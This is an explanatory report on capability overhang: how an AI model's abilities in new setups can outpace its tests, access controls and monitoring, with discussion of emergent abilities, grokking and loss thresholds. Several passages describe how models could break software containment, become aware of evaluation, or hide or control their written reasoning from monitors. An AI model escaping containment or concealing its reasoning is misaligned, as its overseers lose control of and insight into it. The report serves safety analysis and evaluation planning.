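# Capability overhang and sudden jumps: how an AI system's abilities outpace its tests, access controls and monitoring

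## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is a gap between what an AI model can do in some available setup and what its developers have tested, permitted or prepared to monitor. Suppose a company tests a new language model as a chat assistant. A tester describes a fault in some software, and the model writes one answer of about a page, without internet access or any way to run code. The answers are poor, so the company settles on light safeguards. Three months later, a customer connects the same model to a computer terminal, lets it work for eight hours, and uses a small program to send every error message back to it for another attempt. The model finds faults that it missed in the test, although nobody has retrained it. The test result was accurate for the chat assistant, but the company was wrong to rely on it for every other use.

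Developers rely on test results to decide who may use a model, with which tools and under what supervision, so if they misjudge what the model can do, they can easily choose the wrong safeguards.

### How developers build a model and draw out its abilities

In a 2026 post proposing a common measure of progress for the industry, OpenAI describes, in simplified form, how a model is developed. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a large, unstructured dataset, and then applies prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out the abilities the model has gained.

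In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers check its progress on text that they held back from training, and their usual measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the average runs over all N tokens of the held-back text. A lower score is better. Using natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. According to the survey *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), this score correlates with how useful a model is on average across many tasks, but developers largely cannot use it to predict when a model will start to show a specific skill. So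 at the end of pretraining, a developer knows how well the model predicts text but still has to find out which specific skills it has.

Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. Post-training is one part of elicitation, the wider work of drawing out a model's abilities through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. A latent ability is one that a trained model has but does not show in the setup used to test it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and so produce a somewhat different model, while a better prompt or a new tool leaves the weights unchanged.

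Most of the tools come in a scaffold, which is software around a model that also gives it memory and repeated steps. Benchmark reports also call it a harness. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, explains that a model alone can answer a question or summarise a document, while a harness such as Codex or Claude Code breaks a large project into tasks that the model can handle one at a time. Scaffolds can have a large effect on test scores. Over roughly the year to December 2024, the top score on the verified version of SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs in open-source software, rose from 4.4% to about 72%, and TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* attributed much of the progress to better scaffolding. The models also improved that year, so the increase does not isolate the scaffolds' contribution.

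The last of these is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task, which serves as a measure of the computation spent on it. A larger budget lets a model reason in writing before it answers, which is called chain of thought. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises a model's abilities but does not lower its perplexity. This makes it hard to judge a model's abilities from its training run alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several developers now scale up computation when models are used, and that agents (models that act through tools) carry out longer tasks more reliably and with less human oversight.

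### Ability as a function of model and setup

Let C(m, s) be the ability of a model m in a setup s, where the setup is everything around the weights that affects what the model can do: instructions, tools, network access, token budget, running time, safeguards and other agents. C has a separate value for each kind of task, which might be the share of those tasks that the model completes. A gap can therefore open in computer security but not in chemistry.

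Tests measure C(m, s_test), and developers choose controls for that level. Use happens at C(m, s_use). The gap between the two is

G = C(m, s_use) − C(m, s_test).

If a model completes 10% of a set of tasks in the test and 45% in use, G is 35 percentage points, with the same m in both terms. An overhang also includes what the model could do in available setups that nobody has tried yet, so the full overhang is the largest value of C(m, s) over all available setups, minus C(m, s_test). The range of available setups keeps growing as people write better scaffolds and falling computation prices make larger budgets affordable. Either change can widen the gap for a model that hasn't changed since its release.

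Nobody can compute that largest value, because nobody can try every setup. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, uses lying as an example. If a model lies in even one of a hundred tests, the tester has strong evidence that it can lie. If it lies in none, the tester has learned only about those hundred situations. A test score is in this sense a lower bound on C, and developers who treat it as an upper bound are also assuming that they tried hard enough.

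### Three ways a gap opens

A developer may train the model m further, or replace it with a stronger successor m′ in the same product, but keep the tests and controls that suited m.

The setup may change while the model stays the same, as in the case of the chat assistant. In practice both often happen together, and then the total gain splits into two parts:

C(m′, s_use) − C(m, s_test) = [C(m′, s_test) − C(m, s_test)] + [C(m′, s_use) − C(m′, s_test)]

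The first bracket is the gain from the new model with the setup held fixed, and the second is the gain from the new setup with the new model held fixed. The two shares could have been different if the calculation had changed the setup first, because a scaffold may help the new model far more than it would have helped the old one. Attributing a jump to "the model" or "the scaffold" therefore requires results for more than two of the four combinations of model and setup.

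A gap also opens when somebody removes a control, misconfigures it or never applies it. Formally, this is another change of s, since safeguards are part of the setup. It deserves separate treatment because the developer may already have known what the model could do. Suppose a company knows that its agent can use a network connection and intends to block the connection, but a wrong setting leaves it open. The company needed to check the setting, because further tests of ability would only have confirmed what it already knew.

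### Controls and what they require

Developers have several kinds of control. Each works only while the model's ability meets some condition, and these conditions differ a good deal from one control to another.

| Control | What the developer does | It holds only if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | Limits the files, accounts and actions open to the model | The model cannot reach a forbidden result by combining permitted actions |
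| Isolation | Runs the model on machines cut off from other systems | The model cannot find and use a flaw in the barrier |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The developer foresaw which requests the model could fulfil harmfully |
| Classifiers | Screens inputs and outputs with a separate model | The screening model recognises harmful content as well as the main model can produce it |
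| Monitoring | Has people or software review the model's actions and, often, its written reasoning | The reviewers can follow the work, at the speed at which the model does it |
| Staged access | Gives the model to a small group first and to others later | Early use brings out the abilities that matter before wide use begins |

Permissions and isolation restrict what a model can reach, whatever its skills, so they seem to be the sturdiest safeguards. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues more generally that capability differs from power, and that a system's effects depend greatly on how people design the environment in which it operates. A very able model with no credentials and no network can do little damage. But recent models have improved most at finding flaws in software, and that skill also applies to the software barriers used to contain them. OpenAI also expects monitoring to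 become harder as its models' perplexity falls further, with today's main methods of auditing a model's alignment degrading and models becoming more aware of when they are being evaluated.

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving access to Claude Mythos Preview in stages. Citing the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the company held it back from general release and offered it first to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own code. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* calls the approach sensible, but points out that Anthropic ran the tests itself and benefits if its product seems uniquely powerful. The article also expects rivals to build models with similar abilities eventually, so Anthropic does not control how long the defenders' head start lasts. Access can also vary by setup. Business Standard's opinion column *AI export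 curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes two later Anthropic deployments, Fable 5 with more safety guardrails and Mythos 5 with fewer. Mythos 5 is only for vetted partners who accept much stricter terms of use.

### Where the term comes from

In writing on machine superintelligence, "overhang" first referred to computer hardware. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". He also considered an AI that improves only slowly until it rents, or seizes, a few orders of magnitude more computing power. It may then progress faster even though its code is no better. In present terms, the added computing power is a change of setup.

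Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reporting on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, turned the idea into a conditional argument. If software is the easy part, the first human-level AI arrives about as soon as hardware permits. It occupies one of the largest machines researchers can afford, leaving little computing power for further copies, so growth afterwards can be no faster than the growth of hardware. If software is the hard part, hardware keeps improving for years past the level required, and when somebody finds the right method, this "hardware overhang" lets them run many copies at once, or very fast ones. On this view, the transition would be gradual if human-level AI arrived early and abrupt if it arrived late. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* later gave the standard definition, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists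 by the time somebody develops the software.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discussed such overhangs. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on the book, participants asked why people would not already have used the spare resources while the AI was still below human level. One possible answer was that a system below some threshold cannot use them at all, just as a system that cannot read gets nothing from a library.

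Events in the 2020s only partly fit the idea. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* recounts that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but this took about four years because manufacturers still had to make the chips. People still use "hardware overhang" to mean existing computing power that a new method or a resumed training run could use at once. Some argue on this basis that a pause in training would only make the later jump larger. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* disputes that argument.

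Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped to extend the word "overhang" from computers to models. In issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2022) commented on a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in larger language models but not in smaller ones. He observed that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and he asked about the abilities nobody had thought to test for. His better-known remark came in March 2023, in the week OpenAI announced GPT-4, which did much better than its predecessors on hard benchmarks, accepted images as well as text, and could take in far longer documents. Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that this combination gave GPT-4 a capability overhang, and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what it could do or how people might misuse it. He expected users to find out collectively over the following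 years. Clark did not measure the overhang, and by his own account nobody could have.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave the phrase an economic meaning. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary users use them, and *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applied it to countries that risk falling behind. All three documents recommend more use of AI. Critics saw a commercial motive in this advice. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* remarked that the warning is also advertising, and the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspected that talk of an overhang was a way to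 avoid admitting that the product has no clear market fit.

This report uses "capability overhang" in a sense close to Clark's, to mean a gap between a system's ability and what its developers have tested, permitted or prepared to monitor. OpenAI's usage figures are still relevant because they show how widely s_use varies within a single product. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Tokens measure effort, and OpenAI calls them an imperfect proxy, so using seven times as many tokens does not imply seven times the ability. If OpenAI gets typical users to work as its heaviest users do, the economic gap will narrow, but the gap that matters for safety will widen unless developers also test at those token budgets.

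### Four explanations

Researchers and developers disagree about how such gaps arise. Some think models gain new abilities at thresholds that nobody can predict, so developers cannot know in advance what to test for. Others think ability grows smoothly and only looks sudden because the measurements are coarse or badly chosen. A third view is that the trained model already has the abilities, and that better prompts, better scaffolds and larger token budgets bring them out. A fourth is that the controls were weak to begin with and would have failed against a less able model too.

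## The view that new abilities appear at thresholds nobody can predict

Few researchers dispute that language models' average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as developers train them with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a power law in which the loss L falls with training computation C roughly as C^−0.05, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%. The case for unpredictable thresholds is that the formula doesn't predict abilities such as arithmetic, translation or finding flaws in software, and that particular abilities appear at points on the curve that nobody identified beforehand.

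A model's average loss can fall smoothly while single abilities jump, because the average covers an enormous number of tokens and very few of them depend on any one skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a digit the model has to work out by adding two numbers. If the model goes from guessing among ten digits to being certain of the right one, its loss on that token drops by ln 10, or about 2.3, and its average loss over the whole text drops by 0.000023, which is too small to notice on a loss curve. Thousands of such changes, each abrupt and at a different time, can add up to a smooth line. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, 2023) gives an example using small networks trained on a mixture of many separate puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly while the average loss followed a power law.

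### The 2022 papers

Ganguli, Hernandez, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out the contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than about 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had no reason to expect 80%. Ganguli and colleagues also described a second source of surprise. People can type anything into such a model, so it may have an ability that nobody discovers until a user happens to ask for it, possibly long after release.

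Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, gave the phenomenon its name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that this definition alone covers too much, since a professional basketball player has abilities he lacked at the age of five but acquired them gradually. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues exclude gradual gains and say that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. The claim matters for safety because such abilities would appear suddenly and unpredictably.

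Two tasks illustrate this view. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until its training computation reached about 2 × 10²² operations (the 13-billion-parameter version), and then its score rose sharply. The score of LaMDA, a Google model, rose in the same way at about 10²³ operations, with 68 billion parameters. The second task, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3's developers had reasonably suspected a flaw in its design, which reads text only from left to right, and had proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same left-to-right design at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which showed that the proposed change wasn't necessary.

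One of the two models crossed the arithmetic threshold with about five times as much computation as the other, so computation alone doesn't set the threshold. A rival explanation is that the jump in arithmetic comes from marking each sum as wholly right or wholly wrong.

### How an ability forms in a small network

Researchers can rarely see what changed in a large language model when its score jumped, but they can in a very small network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, which works like addition on a clock: on a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 gives 3. They showed a network part of the table and tested it on the rest. In one run, the network got almost all the training examples right within a thousand steps. It showed very little ability on the unseen examples until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million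 to master them. They called this delayed jump "grokking". Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) took such a network apart in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Theirs learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, from 30% of all possible pairs. After the jump, they found that it was doing trigonometry. It first represents each number as an angle, through the values cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines these to get the angle of the sum:

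cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and likewise for the sine. Finally it gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With one frequency w, the neighbours of the correct answer score almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores for a handful of frequencies (five in the main example), and the wrong answers largely cancel out.

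Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in saved stages of training. One of their measures, restricted loss, is the network's error when they delete everything except the frequencies the algorithm uses. The other, excluded loss, is its error on the training examples when they delete only those frequencies. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, its score on unseen pairs hardly moved, but restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, so the network was building the algorithm and coming to rely on it. The score on unseen pairs jumped only between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers.

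So an ability that appears suddenly in the test scores may have been forming gradually for most of the training run. This is of limited help to developers, because Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had worked out the algorithm, and they acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Grokking also differs from the jumps that Wei and colleagues describe. It happens over time in one tiny network that sees the same few thousand examples repeatedly, and it depends on scarce data and weight decay. The jumps in Wei and colleagues' work occur between models of different sizes, most of which see much of their text only once or a few times.

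*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to real language models. An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", for example, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers tracked the training of models of many sizes and found that those with at least two layers formed induction heads in a narrow window early on. In the same window, the models became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. This change appeared as a visible bump in the overall loss curves, probably because repetition is so common in text, but rarer skills would not show up this way.

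### OpenAI's loss thresholds

These papers concern small networks and models that are several generations old. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a much larger claim of the same kind in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models after pretraining and before post-training) since GPT-3.5, and said which abilities appeared at which values. The middle column below assumes his figures use natural logarithms and converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token.

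| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, which he expects but cannot name |

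In the middle column, the typical probability of the correct token rises by only ten percentage points between a model that could hold a conversation and one that settled questions mathematicians had left open. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and he thinks OpenAI may have no tests today for whatever abilities appear next. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart, in a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

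The mathematics result is the best documented of these. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year to evaluate them. When it moved to a model at about 0.76, the models began solving one problem after another. Extrapolating from this, Pachocki thinks a similar run of results is conceivable in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He grants that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. That difference could matter a good deal, since a proof can be tested without a computing cluster, but he replies that researchers in his field have also missed simple ideas for years.

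### Problems with the thresholds

Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after he had seen both. Models with lower loss were generally also newer, and used more computation and later post-training methods, so sorting the models by date would put the abilities in much the same order. The association is real, but it cannot show that 0.8 or 0.76 has any special significance. He gave his figure for the next window in advance, but he named no ability to go with it, and a forecast of some further transformative ability is hard to prove wrong.

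The choice of text matters too. The main dataset is OpenAI's own code, which Pachocki says he used because the company relies on it most. He concedes that the ability to predict code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. The same problem applies, less strongly, to later models. If a developer adds more code to the training data, loss on code will fall further than loss on other text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the results on ten benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset. At the small scale they tested, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times. If data has mattered as much at OpenAI, part of the fall on its chart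 may reflect a closer match between training text and test text. A measure based on code will also naturally track skill in cybersecurity, whether or not it tracks other abilities.

Even on a single dataset, a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, and that it favours a more confident model only if accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.60. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.10 on two, so it gets only eight right, but its loss is lower, at 0.47. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers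 at Google DeepMind also object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is. Measured loss is this floor plus the model's avoidable error. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's code would remove about 15% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.3, but about 44% if it were 0.6. Pachocki raises this difficulty and expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger leaps as models approach the floor. Equal distances on his chart therefore need not mean equal progress, and nobody can calculate the correction without knowing the floor.

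### The bend in the curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out its internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If abilities do depend on loss, the rate determines how much warning developers get. A developer would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in about five to six months at the later rate, compared with around three years at the earlier one. The later line covers less than a year of models, though, so it is a weak basis for extrapolation.

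Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, has raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, noting that the held-out dataset is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss of a model that predicts the text equally well rises from 0.90 to 1.00. An uncorrected change in that direction would hide real progress between the two models and make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the switch.

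Others accept that the bend is real but disagree about its cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as rare confirmation from inside a closed company that pretraining still yields gains. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. In this account, the company applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then made use of computing power it already had. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim to have proved it.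 If it is right, the bend is a release of hardware overhang and is partly a one-off. Outsiders who knew about the failed runs could then have expected some catching up, though not the particular abilities that came with it.

### Gains that the loss does not show

The most damaging objection to using loss as a guide to abilities is that abilities can grow while loss barely changes. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. GPT-5.2 was a far more capable product than GPT-4, so most of that period's new abilities appeared without pretraining loss crossing a threshold.

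Anthropic's figures show that models with almost the same loss can score very differently on benchmarks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o and o1 have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from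 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 has o1's extended reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher, so pretraining still helps. But going from GPT-4o to o3 raised the score by more than twice as much, at practically the same loss.

Pachocki could answer this, since he treats later methods as ways to draw out abilities that a model gained in pretraining. He says GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning to good effect, which prompted OpenAI to train reasoning models. On that reading, o1's abilities became possible at the 0.91 threshold, and OpenAI took until late 2024 to bring them out. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any gain at constant loss can count as an ability that was latent all along. It also makes the theory much less useful in practice. If abilities can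 take over a year and a half to appear after the loss reaches the value that makes them possible, a developer who watches the loss will not know when to expect them.

A better test would compare models from different developers. If loss governs which abilities a model has, another company's model with the same loss should have similar latent abilities, whatever its age or cost. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, measured the loss of its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. These two figures are more comparable than most because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. The next step is to give both base models the same post-training and see whether the same abilities emerge. Until someone does, the result shows that loss can be compared across companies, but leaves open whether abilities appear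 at the same loss in different companies' models.

### Consequences for tests and controls

If new abilities do appear without warning, developers cannot test for the ones they have not thought of. CSET likewise argues that nobody can forecast a skill that nobody thought to measure. Refusal training and classifiers have the same limit, because someone must first list the dangerous requests. Permissions and isolation need no such list, which is a reason to rely on them when a new model is least understood, provided that the model cannot get around them.

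An unforeseen ability could also make others harder to find. According to IT之家, Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. A developer who reads that reasoning to look for unforeseen abilities would then see less of it as such abilities became more likely.

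How bad the problem is depends on what was unpredictable, and the evidence is weaker than the view suggests. In the best-known cases, somebody already had a test. GPT-3's developers had chosen to try it on addition, and OpenAI had been posing open problems for over a year before the solutions came. Nobody foresaw the timing, but developers can cope with that by running existing tests more often, including on partly trained models and before staff begin to use a new one, since the mathematics results first appeared inside OpenAI. Those tests would all miss a kind of ability nobody had imagined. There are few clear examples of this, but there would be few in any case because, as Clark noted, such abilities come to light only through tests.

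## The view that progress is smooth and most jumps come from measurement

A test that marks each answer only as right or wrong can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scoring explains the apparent jumps in many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. On this view, the underlying skill was growing steadily, and a developer who had measured it on a finer scale could have predicted the jump.

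### How a pass mark produces a jump

Suppose a task takes n steps and fails if any step is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of getting one step right | Completes a 10-step task | Completes a 50-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
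| 0.99 | 90% | 60% |

When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps out of 50 rises by a tenth, from 45 to 49.5, but the number of completed tasks rises more than a hundredfold.

Small tests make the effect worse. At p = 0.90, a developer who tries 100 of the 50-step tasks has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. At p = 0.80, the model would need about 70,000 attempts for each success. In both cases the developer would probably record no successes and conclude that the model lacks the ability.

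The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time: n = ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p). This is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage every year, the length grows exponentially.

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the scaling laws and assume that the loss on each token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of the correct token is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. For an answer of n tokens, the score when every token must be correct is about pⁿ, which bends sharply when plotted against model size. The expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p), which has no such bend.

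Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in a single step. Suppose that four successively larger models give the correct answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their usual marks are 0, 0, 1 and 1, because the mark depends only on which option the model rates more likely. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, falls from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 (lower is better).

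### What happened when the metric gave partial credit

The researchers tested this on the arithmetic that had made GPT-3 the standard example of emergence. They had four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, the ability to get four- and five-digit answers right seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer, and the scores improved steadily with model size. When they counted exact answers again on a much larger set of problems, even the smallest model did better than chance, which showed that it had earlier scored zero because the test had too few problems.

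Most other models with supposed emergent abilities were not open to outsiders, so the researchers turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If emergence is a property of the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, it appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. The researchers could re-score one model family, LaMDA, because its outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

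"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures fell smoothly as the network grew. But the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the measure counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off. A network that reads handwritten digits behaved similarly when it had to get a whole group of digits right.

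This is strong evidence that a pass mark can create a jump, but the evidence that nothing abrupt happened in GPT-3 is weaker. The researchers had only four model sizes, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next. A smooth line through four points cannot rule out a sudden change in that gap. Selection also weakens the evidence for sudden jumps. BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics for each and about 10 model families, or close to 90,000 combinations (the paper says a million), and some of them would show a jump by chance.

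Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented the result under the heading that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. Schaeffer and colleagues make the much narrower claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. They add that nothing in their paper implies language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Why a jump in completed tasks still matters

Harm often depends on completing every step of a task. An intruder who gets only 45 of the 50 steps of an attack right has usually stolen nothing. If a model's success rate on such attacks goes from 0.5% to 60% between two releases, the danger has jumped, even if its skill at each step grew smoothly. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes the same objection. It argues that for general abilities people ultimately care about the all-or-nothing measure,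 and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict it from the smooth one. The plan also warns that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has shown them what to look for. Some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have no obvious way to give partial credit.

Predicting pⁿ from p also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model can easily do 49 of a task's 50 steps but cannot do the other one. It gets 98% of the steps right, so the formula predicts that it will finish the task 36% of the time, but it never does. When a later model learns the missing step, the success rate jumps from zero to nearly 100%, a real threshold that partial credit hides because the share of correct steps rises by only two points.

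A model's success rate can also jump when it learns to check its own work. If it gets 90% of steps right on the first try and then learns to find and fix 90% of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%. Its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to 60%, although its first-try accuracy has not changed.

Retries make a model dangerous at a lower success rate. At a success rate of 0.5%, somebody who can make 500 separate attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that failures have minor consequences and a success is easy to recognise. A developer who waits for the success rate to rise sharply would then act too late. For dangerous tasks, it is safer to record how far the model gets and where it fails while it still completes almost none of them.

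### Thresholds that survive partial credit

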